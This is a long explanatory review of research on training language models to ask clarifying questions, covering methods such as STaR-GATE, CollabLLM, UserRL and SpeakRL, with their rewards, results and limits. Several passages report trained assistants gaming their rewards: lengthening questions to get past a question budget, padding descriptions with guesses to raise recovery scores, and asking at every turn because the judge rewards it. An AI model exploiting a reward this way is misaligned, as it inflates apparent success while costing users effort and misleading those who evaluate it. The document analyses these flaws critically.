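These experiments differ from Zhang and colleagues' in their models, training and scoring, so they don't prove that hints caused the 12.9-point rise. But they make it unlikely that asking about a clear question normally helps that much. Hints probably explain part of the gain, and repeating the training with a simulated user that knows the intended reading but not the answer would show how much. The gains on ambiguous questions should hold up better, since a person can say they mean the 1999 version of *Annie* without knowing who was in it.

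Researchers can also check for more than exact leaks. Pranav and colleagues had a language model judge 667 of their simulated user's answers to each of two trained assistants, checking whether the assistant had asked for every hidden detail each answer revealed. The assistants nearly always had. But 31% of the answers to one assistant contained two or more hidden details, although the rules allowed only one at a time. In factual question answering, a similar judge could flag replies that a person who didn't know the answer couldn't have written.

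### Longer conversations and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues state several limits. They tested factual answers of a few words, and their assistant can ask at most one question. It can't follow up on a vague reply, list the answers to two or three likely readings, or decline to answer. They say that applying the method to another task would require only several people's expected results for each request and a suitable measure of success. Both are easy to get for trivia, where a program can compare names or dates, but much harder for a travel plan or an essay.

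Later researchers still judge a reply by what follows it, but they have changed how far ahead they look. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the conversation that would follow each reply, for tasks such as writing a document with the user, and rewards the reply for its long-term contribution. It reports 18.5% higher task performance than its baselines on average. *RLHS* (2025) applies the same reasoning to advice. A simulated user buys something on a chatbot's recommendation, finds out whether the product meets their needs, and only then rates the chatbot. This could also expose advice that sounds good but turns out badly, which a rater couldn't know when judging immediately.

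Other methods score each question separately. Li and colleagues reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A separate, fixed model calculates the reward, which would drift if the assistant calculated it while being trained. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant writes several questions at the same point in a task, a simulated user that follows strict rules answers each one, and the reward depends on how much the assistant learns from each answer.

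Scoring conversations one at a time can reward lucky guesses. An assistant that guesses the 1982 *Annie* gets full marks whenever the simulated user happens to mean that version. Berant and colleagues therefore find which strategy, such as asking and then answering, does best on average over all the readings of the question, and train only on conversations that followed it. Averaging over users in a double-turn preference serves the same purpose.

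Zhang, Bao and colleagues extend the method to several questions in a row. They remove parts of real requests to a commercial assistant and use those parts as the hidden information. Before training, a strong language model that can see the hidden information proposes several questions at each point in the conversation, and a simulated user answers them. They treat conversations in which the same details have come out as the same state, which keeps the map of possible conversations small enough to reuse. The assistant trains on this map and never sees the hidden information.

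Each question on the map gets a reward with two parts. The first depends on how many hidden details the user's answer reveals, up to a limit. For the second, the program samples several continuations of the conversation after that question, scores each by how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, subtracts a small penalty for every turn, and averages the results. A question that reveals two minor details might earn more from the first part than one that reveals the user's goal, but the second part can reverse that.

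To see what looking ahead adds, they trained the assistant again without it. On requests with both the goal and the details missing, the assistant recovered almost as many details per turn (0.84 instead of 0.87), but its final answers were worse, with coverage falling from 0.67 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the reward for immediate details instead, coverage hardly changed (0.66). On requests with only the goal obscured, coverage fell by 0.06 without looking ahead and by 0.04 without the immediate reward.

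These gains depend on a simulated user that reveals a detail whenever the model asks about it. Real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to elaborate, so Zhang, Bao and colleagues describe their results as a likely upper bound.

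## How can a model learn to ask about a user's hidden preferences?

Zhang and colleagues could score a clarifying question because each of their simulated users wanted one short answer that a program could check. Many requests have no such answer. The best reply to "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" depends on the user's field, experience and worries, and two good replies may not share a single sentence. In *STaR-GATE*, Chinmaya Andukuri, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues at Stanford train an assistant to ask about such details. Each simulated user has a hidden persona, a short description of an invented person, and the assistant is rewarded when its questions make a reply written for that person more probable.

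### Letting the model ask

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews the user to learn what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tried it on three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is moral to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings count as valid email addresses. Of the 388 people they recruited, some spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, while others labelled examples or wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each person had told it.

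Interviewing usually worked at least as well as the alternatives. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in every subject, although there were too few participants to confirm this for the moral one. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing. They were poor at describing their own preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. People who had described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward.

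GPT-4 could interview users with only a prompt, but Andukuri and colleagues argue that prompting gives little control over what a model asks and often produces questions that don't help with the task.

### Training on successful attempts

The training half of the method comes from *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A model writes out its reasoning for thousands of problems. The program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tunes the original model on it, and has the improved model try the problems again. Nobody has to write or check the reasoning. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times its size trained to answer directly.

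*STaR-GATE* uses conversations where STaR uses reasoning. It needs a different filter, since a conversation about interview advice doesn't end in a correct answer.

### One round of the loop

Three language models take part. The assistant, which the paper calls the Questioner, sees the request and the person's name. A role-played user, the Roleplayer, holds the persona. A third model, the Oracle, sees both the persona and the request. A round goes like this:

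1. The Oracle writes a reply tailored to the person, called the gold response. It sees no conversation.
2. The assistant questions the simulated user, whose instructions call for answers of fewer than three sentences, though some run longer. The program runs ten conversations for each pair of persona and request, with up to three questions each.
3. A frozen copy of the starting assistant calculates how probable the gold response is after each conversation. The program keeps the best of the ten.
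4. The assistant writes its own reply to the request, based on the conversation that the program kept.
5. Training starts from the original assistant and teaches it to reproduce those questions and that reply. It skips the user's answers, so the assistant doesn't learn to talk like the user.

The trained assistant then asks the questions in the next round, with other personas and requests. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds.

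The score in step 3 is

score(s) = log p₀(g | t, s)

where t is the request, s the conversation, g the gold response and p₀ the probability according to the starting assistant. A language model assigns a probability to each word given everything before it, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of these numbers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle because the product for a long reply is tiny.

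Suppose someone asks what to cook tonight. Her persona is a vegetarian nurse who gets home late and hates washing up, and the Oracle replies "Make one-pan chickpea curry." In one conversation, the assistant asks which cuisine she likes, and she says she enjoys most things. In another it asks about her diet, and she says she is vegetarian. In the last it asks what dinner has to be like tonight, and she says vegetarian, with as little washing up as possible. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores are:

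| Question | "Make" | "one-pan" | "chickpea" | "curry" | Whole reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cuisine? | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | −10.8 |
| Any dietary rules? | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | −8.5 |
| What does dinner have to be like? | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.002 | −6.2 |

Each useful fact makes one word ten times more probable and adds 2.3 to the score. The program keeps the last conversation and discards the other two. Subtracting the score of the same reply with no conversation would show how much each conversation helped, but the program can skip that step because the number is the same for all three candidates and doesn't change their ranking.

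STaR's filter discards a problem if none of the model's attempts succeeds, whereas *STaR-GATE* always keeps one conversation in ten, even if all ten were poor. Either filter lets the model learn only from things it already does occasionally. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer to a problem it had failed and letting it reason backwards. *STaR-GATE* has no equivalent, but Zhang, Bao and colleagues address a similar problem by having a model that can see the hidden information propose questions.

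### Keeping the assistant able to answer

The score depends only on the conversation, so an assistant trained only on the winning questions would get no practice at answering. Andukuri and colleagues tried this, and the assistant's answers got worse with every round. In their example, an astrophysicist wants interview advice. The assistant asks about her background, and after she describes it, the assistant asks how she plans to highlight her research experience instead of giving advice.

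Their remedy, which they call regularisation, is a penalty on how far the assistant's replies drift from those of the previous round. They implement it as step 4 of the loop, in which the assistant from the previous round generates its most probable reply and the program adds that reply to the training example after the questions.

Training the assistant on the Oracle's replies, which GPT-4 wrote with full knowledge of the persona, made it invent things. After Zara had talked about astrophysics and sailing, this version called her a writer and suggested that she rehearse with "your pet python, Nimbus". The Oracle's replies mention details that never came up in the conversation, so an assistant that imitates them learns to produce details it has no source for. This version's replies were at first worse than the untrained assistant's and ended up about equal to them. Its conversations still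 scored slightly higher than those of the standard method. A high score therefore indicates that the questions drew out useful information, but the assistant may still fail to use it in its replies.

### What the experiment found

Andukuri and colleagues took 550 requests from a public collection, such as "Can you recommend me a good book to read", and had GPT-4 write 110 personas. They combined these into 25,500 persona-request pairs, each with a gold response, and used 25,000 for training and 500 (10 personas with 50 requests each) for testing. The assistant was Mistral 7B, the simulated user was the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and GPT-4 was the Oracle.

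GPT-4 was also the judge. It read the persona, the request and two replies in random order, one from the trained assistant and one from the original, and picked the reply that better matched the person's background and preferences. After two rounds, it picked the trained assistant's reply in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The standard error is about 2.6 points, so the difference from 50% is not plausibly due to chance.

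Better questions account for only part of the improvement. When the original assistant wrote replies from the trained assistant's conversations, GPT-4 preferred them to the original assistant's usual replies 57% of the time after two rounds of training and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues think the original assistant had never learned to use such conversations. Most of the improvement therefore depended on training the assistant both to ask questions and to reply.

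Andukuri and colleagues also checked how much of the score came from learning about the particular person. They had the simulated user answer from someone else's persona and scored the gold response as before. The scores were much lower but still rose with training. The researchers point out that the personas overlap; for example, one person enjoys art and music and another enjoys jazz.

The gains partly transferred to other simulated users. When Mistral 7B played the user instead of Mixtral, GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's replies 65% of the time after two rounds. With Google's Gemma 7B, the figure peaked at 62% after one round. The smaller models may have been worse at playing a person, but Andukuri and colleagues still recommend training with several simulated users. The choice of Oracle mattered less. With Llama 3 8B as both assistant and simulated user, the trained assistant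 won 66% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the Oracle and 65% when Llama was also the Oracle.

None of these experiments shows whether the assistant learned when to ask, because its prompt tells it to ask a question at every turn, under threat of a $2,000 charge for answering instead. The program also controls when the questions stop.

### How reliable is GPT-4 as the judge?

In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) trained their own version of *STaR-GATE* and had GPT-4 compare every pair of replies in both orders. GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's reply 82.0% of the time when it came first and 65.7% when it came second. Random ordering should cancel this effect, and the average of 73.8% is reassuringly close to the original 72%. But because order shifted the preference rate by 16 points, GPT-4 is a crude judge of methods that differ by less than that.

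Dou and Liu mainly criticize *STaR-GATE* for learning only from the best conversations, so training doesn't discourage the bad ones. Their method adds preference training on the best and worst of the ten conversations, with separate weights for the questions and the final reply. Their method won 83% of comparisons, averaged over both orders. Preference training alone, without first imitating the good conversations, won only 61%, well below *STaR-GATE*. They suggest that noise in the simulated conversations caused the weaker result.

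A larger worry is that a model may not be able to tell what someone would like from a description of them. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) compared models' judgements with people's real preferences and found low and inconsistent agreement. Agreement rose above 80% on two-way choices when the model could say how sure it was and they counted only its confident judgements. Other people who judged from the same kind of description did about as well as the models, so the descriptions may contain too little information.

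Model judges do far better when they are given an explicit list of what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with such a list favoured the same reply as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Those pairs were easy to tell apart, since the annotators gave the better replies an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. In *STaR-GATE*, GPT-4 had a biography but no list, which is closer to the task that Dong, Hu and Collier studied. The 72% is therefore good evidence that the trained assistant's replies fit the persona more visibly, but weaker evidence that a person like Zara would be happier with them.

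### An invented person and an invented wish

Zara's case also shows what can go wrong in training. Andukuri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write personas who could appear in a story with a complex plot. Zara works at a research station in the Andes, learned to sail from her father in Croatia, and exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger who sent her a message in a bottle. Few users are like this, and most of these details are irrelevant to a job interview.

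The Oracle had instructions to leave out irrelevant traits, but its reply to Zara compares unexpected interview questions to her letters and recommends a calming routine because sailing calms her. A conversation that mentions sailing or the letters should make this reply more probable and so score higher. The loop would then reward an assistant for asking a job applicant about her hobbies. The assistant's prompt also encourages such questions by telling it to ask about the user's likes, dislikes and social life.

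The simulated user also makes things up. When the trained assistant asked about weaknesses, Zara replied that she sometimes struggles to explain her ideas without technical language, which isn't in her persona. The assistant's first piece of advice addressed this weakness, as a good adviser's would for a real applicant. But the Oracle wrote its reply from the persona alone and couldn't take the weakness into account, so the score is unlikely to reward the most useful question in the conversation.

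Even for a realistic persona, the gold response is only one of many replies the person might like. The nurse in the example above would probably be just as happy with a one-pan lentil soup, but a conversation that pointed towards soup would score lower than one that pointed towards curry. The score also depends partly on phrasing. Averaging over many personas and requests should reduce this noise, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as GPT-4's tendency to mention hobbies.

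Li, Tamkin and colleagues repeated their interviews with GPT-4 playing invented personas, which gives some evidence of how well personas can stand in for people. For articles and email addresses, the methods that worked better with the personas generally worked better with the human participants too, but this didn't hold for moral judgements. Book recommendations and recipes are probably more like the articles than the moral questions, which is a point in favour of *STaR-GATE*, although Andukuri and colleagues didn't test their assistant with real people.

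### Likelihood or a matching answer?

When a correct answer exists, researchers can compare the likelihood score with a direct check. Zhang and colleagues did this in their experiment on double-turn preferences. They ranked the same candidate questions in two ways, by matching answers and by how probable each user's expected answer became, as in *STaR-GATE*. The table gives the F1 scores after training on each ranking.

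| Model | Ambiguous, likelihood | Ambiguous, matching | One answer, likelihood | One answer, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemma | 26.8 | 28.6 | 37.3 | 40.7 |

Matching did better than the likelihood ranking on the ambiguous questions with all three models, by 1.8 to 4.3 points. On questions with one answer, the likelihood ranking was slightly ahead for Llama 3. Over the whole test, it beat the ordinary reward model with Llama 3 and Gemma but did worse with Llama 2.

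One reason for the gap may be that a higher probability doesn't always change the answer. Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?" and mean different versions. After one question, the right actress has a probability of 0.4 for each user, while a wrong one has 0.5. After another question, the right actress has 0.9 for one user and 0.1 for the other two. The right actress's probabilities add up to 1.2 after the first question and 1.1 after the second, so the first scores higher on likelihood. But the assistant gives its most probable answer, so all three users get the wrong name after the first question, while at least one gets the right name after the second, which therefore scores higher on matching.

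The comparison slightly favours matching, because the final test also checks whether answers match. Zhang and colleagues also used the likelihoods to build preference pairs, whereas *STaR-GATE* imitates the best conversation, so the comparison tests the likelihood score but not the whole *STaR-GATE* method.

If the reward required an exact match with the Oracle's reply, almost every conversation about interview advice would score zero and the assistant would learn almost nothing. Likelihood can still rank conversations when none of them leads to that exact reply, so it can be used for open-ended requests. It is a less reliable measure of the finished reply. Dou and Liu found that from the third round on, their assistants' questions kept improving by this score, but their replies did not improve steadily.

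## How does reinforcement learning over whole conversations teach a model to ask?

*STaR-GATE* trains an assistant to imitate the best of ten conversations. Reinforcement learning also uses the other nine, because it makes the assistant's words less probable when a conversation scores below average. The score usually comes only at the end, after several questions and a final answer, so every question gets the same number as feedback.

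### Credit for early questions

Suppose a user is thinking of one of eight animals, and the assistant scores 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. It asks three yes-or-no questions, each of which rules out half of the remaining animals. Its chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, then to 1. The value of a question is how much it raises this chance, so the three questions have values of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their total value is 7/8, the final chance minus the starting chance. The intermediate chances always cancel out like this if the assistant makes good use of the answers, so Pranav and colleagues can reward only the final result and still reward the total value of the questions.

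Judging questions one at a time can be misleading, because a question's value depends on the others asked. The first question in the game seems to be worth the least only because it came first, and it would have been worth 1/2 if the assistant had asked it last. Some questions are useful only because they help the assistant choose the next one. The answer to "Is this trip for work?" may not change which flight an assistant would book, but it helps the assistant decide whether to ask next about the time of a meeting or about the price. An assistant that got credit only for the immediate effect of each question would learn to skip that one.

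In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on games with a simulated user. They first considered giving each turn only the reward it produced, but most turns produced none and training quickly collapsed. They point out that a question with zero reward may still have narrowed down the possibilities.

The simplest way to divide credit among the turns is to give each one the same amount, based on the score of the whole conversation. A useless question in a good conversation then gets credit it doesn't deserve. But useless questions turn up in bad conversations too, so over many conversations the undeserved credit and blame roughly balance. Qian and colleagues got their best average results this way, and two more elaborate methods did slightly worse. However, the assistant needs a lot of practice to learn this way.

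### Scoring the recovered details

Pranav and colleagues apply equal credit to requests for pictures, as in the caution-sign case. The language model that splits each description into facts also weights each fact from 0 to 1 by how much the picture would change if the fact were different. For example, the horse and buggy on the sign has a weight of 0.9.

They call the score recovered utility:

u_rec(y) = Σ wᵢ χᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ

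Both sums run over the hidden details only. Here y is the assistant's final description, wᵢ is the weight of detail i, and χᵢ(y) is 1 if the judge finds that detail in the description and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the program had hidden three details: the horse and buggy (0.9), the weathering of the sign (0.6) and a tree in the scene (0.5). The assistant learns about the first two but not the tree. Its recovered utility is (0.9 + 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. With equal weights it would be 2/3, or about 0.67, because missing the tree would lower the score as much as missing either of the other details.

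In practice, the choice between equal and unequal weights makes little difference to the scores. Pranav and colleagues train with equal weights, and when they scored the same test conversations both ways, the average scores differed by at most 0.014 and ranked the assistants identically. The weights matter more for choosing which details to hide, because the program picks important ones more often. A detail with a weight of 0.9 is nearly twice as likely to be its first pick as one with a weight of 0.5. Real people may instead mention the most important things first. If so, asking helps more in these tests than in ordinary use.

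The descriptions come from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long captions written by people. Of 2,000 descriptions, Pranav and colleagues kept the 479 that split into at least 20 details. They used 290 for training, 111 for choosing the best version of the assistant and 78 for the final test. The program hides a random number of details for each picture, from 1 to 15, so that the assistant can't learn to expect a fixed number.

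### One training step

In each step, the assistant (Qwen3-8B, a small open model) holds 32 separate conversations about each of eight requests. The program scores all 256 conversations and subtracts from each score the average score for its request.

Suppose a request leaves out three equally weighted details: the horse and buggy, the weathering and the blue sky. The assistant guesses the blue sky every time. In half of its conversations it also asks what the sign shows and learns about the horse and buggy, for a score of 2/3. In the other half it asks about the season, learns nothing and scores 1/3. Subtracting the average score of 1/2 leaves +1/6 for the conversations about the sign and −1/6 for the ones about the season. The correct guess about the sky raises every score and the average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect these differences.

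The program then adjusts everything the assistant wrote accordingly, including its private reasoning, its questions and the final description. The assistant therefore keeps practising how to use the answers, unlike in the first version of *STaR-GATE*.

This procedure does not discourage long reasoning. Late in training, the assistant's reasoning grew from about 1,300 to 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call within seven steps, and Pranav and colleagues stopped the run at step 283. They used the version from step 219, when scores on the 111 validation pictures had levelled off.

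### Better questions or better guesses?

Pranav and colleagues tested the assistant before and after training in several situations. The table shows the average share of the hidden details that appeared in its final description.

| Situation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15% | 14% |
| The assistant decides when to stop, with at most two questions per hidden detail | 12% | 70% |
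| One question per hidden detail, but the user may stop answering early | 28% | 69% |
| One question per hidden detail, and the user answers them all | 28% | 78% |

(The 12% and 70% follow from the coefficients of the paper's regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition.)

Training hardly changed the assistant's result in the test without questions (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so its rise from 28% to 78% with questions did not come from learning what photographs usually contain and filling the gaps with better guesses. By subtraction, its questions added about 13 percentage points before training and about 65 after.

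However, this test doesn't separate asking questions from using the answers. Training also changed how the assistant writes its description, so the assistant may have become better at including what the user said. In *STaR-GATE*, most of the improvement depended on training both skills. Pranav and colleagues could separate the two skills by having the untrained Qwen3-8B write descriptions from the trained assistant's conversations.

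The other rows show how the result depends on the question budget. The user who may stop early answers about two-thirds of the questions on average. This lowered the trained assistant's result by 9 points but did not lower the untrained assistant's, so the untrained assistant's later questions seem to have helped very little. When the untrained assistant could decide whether to ask, it rarely did, and it recovered about as much as it did by guessing. The trained assistant asked nearly seven questions on average, when there were between eight and nine hidden details to find. It recovered less than it did with the full number of questions, and Pranav and colleagues' analysis suggests this was because it asked fewer questions, not worse ones. It had no practice at stopping, because during training it always had to ask until its budget ran out.

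These figures are averages over pictures with 1 to 15 hidden details. Because the budget grows with the number of hidden details, the figures don't show how well the assistant would do with, say, three questions when ten details are missing. As a rough guide, the regression found that in conversations about the same picture, each additional answer was associated with about 3.4 more points of recovered utility, averaged over trained and untrained assistants.

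The same language model played the user in training and in these tests, so the results don't show that what the assistant learned transfers to other users. Pranav and colleagues also tested the assistant with people.

### What the recovery score misses

The prompt tells the assistant to ask "one short clarifying question", but after training its questions were over 20 words longer, and the answers were longer too. The budget limits the number of questions but not their length, so the assistant gains by fitting more into each one. Pranav and colleagues checked the simulated user's answers and found that for 81% of the details revealed, the assistant had named only the topic and not the detail itself. For example, it asks what a sign looks like and learns that it is weathered.

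The simulated user answers only one thing at a time, which limits this strategy but doesn't prevent it. When the regression holds the length of the questions, answers and descriptions constant, the trained assistant's advantage with a fully patient user falls from 51 points to 28. The 51 points are still a fair measure of its improvement, since longer questions are part of what it learned, but a good part of that improvement comes with more reading and writing for the user.

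The score also gives a description credit for every hidden detail it contains, without penalizing wrong details or the omission of something the user asked for. An assistant could exploit this by writing long descriptions full of guesses. A second version, which Pranav and colleagues trained with a user who sometimes stopped answering early, may have learned to do this. Its descriptions were about 130 words longer than the untrained assistant's, although the prompt asks for 100 to 180 words. Without asking questions, it recovered 18.2% of the hidden details, compared with 14.8% before training.

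The main version's descriptions were only about four words longer, so this kind of guessing can't explain its 78%. Pranav and colleagues also made pictures from the descriptions and measured how similar they were to the original photographs. The trained assistant's pictures were closer than the untrained one's whenever it could ask questions. This check is useful because wrong details that don't affect the recovery score should make the picture less like the photograph.

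### Rewarding each question

The final score works well here because a judge can check the facts in a description of a photograph one by one. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead reward each question separately when the task is to write a professional document such as a lesson plan. A long document can be good in ways that the reference answer doesn't mention, and early in training few conversations include a useful question, so the final score is a poor guide to which questions helped.

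Their tasks come from 266 professionals in 25 fields. The assistant sees the aim of the document and the facts of the case, but not the steps an expert would follow or the sections the document must have. It can ask up to five questions. For each question, the simulated user lists the hidden sentences it would need to answer. The question earns a reward of 1 if the list has at least one sentence and 0 otherwise.

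The trained assistant, based on Qwen-2.5-7B, only asks the questions. GPT-4o then writes the document, and a judge checks it against a list of requirements. Documents based on the trained assistant's questions met 65% of the requirements, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 46% for a model given supervised fine-tuning on made-up conversations. The trained assistant's result was also 18% better than that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Because GPT-4o wrote all the documents, the difference must come from the conversations, which makes this cleaner evidence of better questions than Pranav and colleagues' test.

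But this reward is the same whether a question draws out one minor sentence or ten sentences. Huang and colleagues' definition also doesn't exclude sentences the user has already revealed, so an assistant could ask the same useful question five times and earn 5.

Training also doesn't take into account whether a person could answer the assistant's question. One task was to write a plan for teaching maths to seven-year-olds, and the trained assistant asked "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to how engaged the pupils are. A teacher would be more likely to ask the assistant that question, though Huang and colleagues describe these questions as incisive. The simulated user can answer it because it has the expert's hidden procedure, but a real teacher who wants help with the plan might have no answer.

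In the human evaluation, three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained assistant's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. The 42% preference in the paper's abstract is the difference between the two. But the annotators judged how well each question would inspire new ideas in a brainstorming session, so they might have preferred a question that nobody could easily answer.

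### Rewarding questions that look good

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) train an assistant that books hotels, trains and restaurants. They also reward single questions, but without checking what the answer reveals. A language model judge reads the conversation so far and gives the question 1 if it is relevant, clear and specific, and 0 otherwise. The assistant can earn another point for putting its reasoning and its question in the required format.

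Each training example is a single turn from one of 25,000 artificial conversations, with the earlier conversation as context. The assistant gets its reward as soon as it asks its question, regardless of whether the booking later succeeds. An early question therefore gets credit only if the judge can already recognize its value.

Even so, the share of completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, apparently because the assistant asked for the right information sooner. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried preference training on pairs of conversations with the same goal, one that succeeded with clarifying questions and one that failed without them. This did almost as well, at 45.7%. The difference between the two methods is well within the variation between runs, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. The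 assistant may also do less well on unfamiliar bookings, because the tests used the same portion of a public collection of booking conversations as the training data.

This judge always gives a reply without a question a score of 0, even if the user has already given all the necessary information, so an assistant that maximised this reward would ask at every turn. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise needless questions. The shorter conversations suggest that this did little harm in their tests, but there are hints of the problem. Near the end of training, the assistant reasoned that it should confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups", which could be a sensible precaution or a question about something the user has just said.

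### Rewarding progress and speed

Qian and colleagues use eight games, five of them for training. In one, the assistant books a trip that suits the user's preferences, and in another it solves a riddle by asking about a strange story. A turn earns a reward when it makes progress. The researchers compared two ways of combining these rewards into a score for the whole conversation. One is simply to add them up. The other is to discount later rewards:

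R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first turn, r₂ from the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an assistant that earns its only point on the third turn scores 0.81, and one that earns it on the sixth scores 0.59. If the rewards were simply added, both would score 1.

Discounting worked better than plain addition. With equal credit for every turn, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 over the eight games with discounting and 0.508 without it. The smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 0.527 with discounting and 0.466 without it, compared with 0.293 before training. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned the games by supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's conversations, and it did worse without that preparation.

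Little of this improvement is in asking clarifying questions. In one of the three games that Qian and colleagues kept out of training, the assistant gets a vague request and has to find out the missing details. A question earns 1.0, 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the importance of the detail it covers, minus 0.2 for each additional detail. This rule discourages the broad questions that Pranav and colleagues' reward allows. Qwen3-4B scored 1.74 on this game before training and 1.81 after. On the trip-booking game, which was in the training, it went from 0.14 to 0.51. Learning to ask about travel preferences seems to have helped only slightly with other vague requests, though the untrained model was already good at the vague-request game and had less room to improve.

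Discounting gives the assistant a reason to finish quickly, and wrong attempts aren't penalized. In the riddle game, the assistant can propose a solution at any time. It earns a reward whenever a proposal is better than its previous best, and it gets feedback from the simulated user on which parts are right. An assistant with 16 turns could learn to keep proposing solutions and rely on this feedback instead of asking questions, which would be reasonable for a riddle but a bad way to book flights.

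### Rewarding what a reply leads to

*CollabLLM* avoids dividing credit among replies by giving each one its own reward, averaged over several simulated continuations of the conversation. A question whose benefit appears two turns later is therefore still rewarded, but every reply needs its own set of simulated conversations. In tests on document writing, this method did better than rewarding replies for their immediate effect, and simulating more turns (up to three) generally helped.

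The score for each conversation has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task score measures the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. λ sets how steep the penalty is, and the penalty can't exceed 1. Engagement is a language model judge's rating of the conversation from 0 to 1.

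The 18.5% gain in task performance is relative to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that encourages it to ask questions. The absolute gains are modest. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of maths problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5%. For documents, word overlap with the target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8 out of 100. Ratings for interactivity improved much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the document task. But training rewarded the model for a very similar rating, so the improvement shows that the training worked as designed but doesn't show that the conversations were more useful.

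Engagement can also outweigh document quality. Suppose one assistant gets a task score of 0.4 for its document and an engagement rating of 0.9, while another gets 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting a length penalty of 0.2 from each total gives the first 1.1 and the second 0.9. Training would favour the assistant that was more pleasant to talk to, even though the other wrote a better document.

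## How do these methods stop a model from asking too much?

When the reward depends only on the final result, an assistant has no incentive to ask fewer questions. Suppose two conversations both end with the right flight to London, one after a single question and the other after six. Both get the full score, so training reinforces the five unnecessary questions along with the useful one. Extra questions also occasionally help and rarely lower the score, so training tends to favour asking more.

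Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, encountered this problem when they trained an agent that could question a simulated user during a task. In a preliminary run with no reward or penalty for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, of which the researchers counted only 2.39 as good. Some general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2, already ask too many questions, but in this case the training itself caused the problem.

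Researchers have four main ways to limit questions. They can favor the direct answer when a question doesn't help, penalize the assistant for asking questions, train it with a simulated user who loses patience, or teach it whether to ask as a separate skill.

### Giving ties to the direct answer

Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer. This matters only for their second model, which can either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. They first fine-tuned this model on examples of both. Then, for each training query, they compared six candidate questions with one direct answer and trained the model on the resulting preference pairs.

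The table shows how often each version asked and how well it did on the whole AmbigQA test. A direct answer takes one assistant turn, and a question followed by an answer takes two, so an average of 1.56 turns means the model asked about 56% of the time.

| Version | Llama 2, turns | Llama 2, F1 | Llama 3, turns | Llama 3, F1 | Gemma, turns | Gemma, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 21.1 | 1 | 24.8 | 1 | 21.1 |
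| Asks or answers, supervised training only | 1.12 | 21.3 | 1.40 | 28.2 | 1.43 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, with double-turn preferences | 1.56 | 24.3 | 1.57 | 29.1 | 1.61 | 24.6 |
| Always asks, with double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 2 | 36.5 | 2 | 33.9 |

Preference training made all three models ask more than supervised training had, because the tie rule is only a very small penalty for asking.

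The clarify-or-answer model also loses much of the benefit of asking. Llama 2 scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 when it always asked. Asking fewer questions explains part of that loss, but probably not all of it. Choosing at random between the always-answering and always-asking models, and asking 56% of the time, should score about 0.44 × 21.1 + 0.56 × 32.8, or roughly 28. A single model trained both to ask and to answer seems to do at least one of them less well.

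### Asking in the right places

Zhang and colleagues scored the model's decisions in two ways. One, direct-answer accuracy, counts answering as correct only if people had marked the question as unambiguous and the model's answer would be right. Otherwise, asking is correct. Llama 2 chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices with the same share of direct answers.

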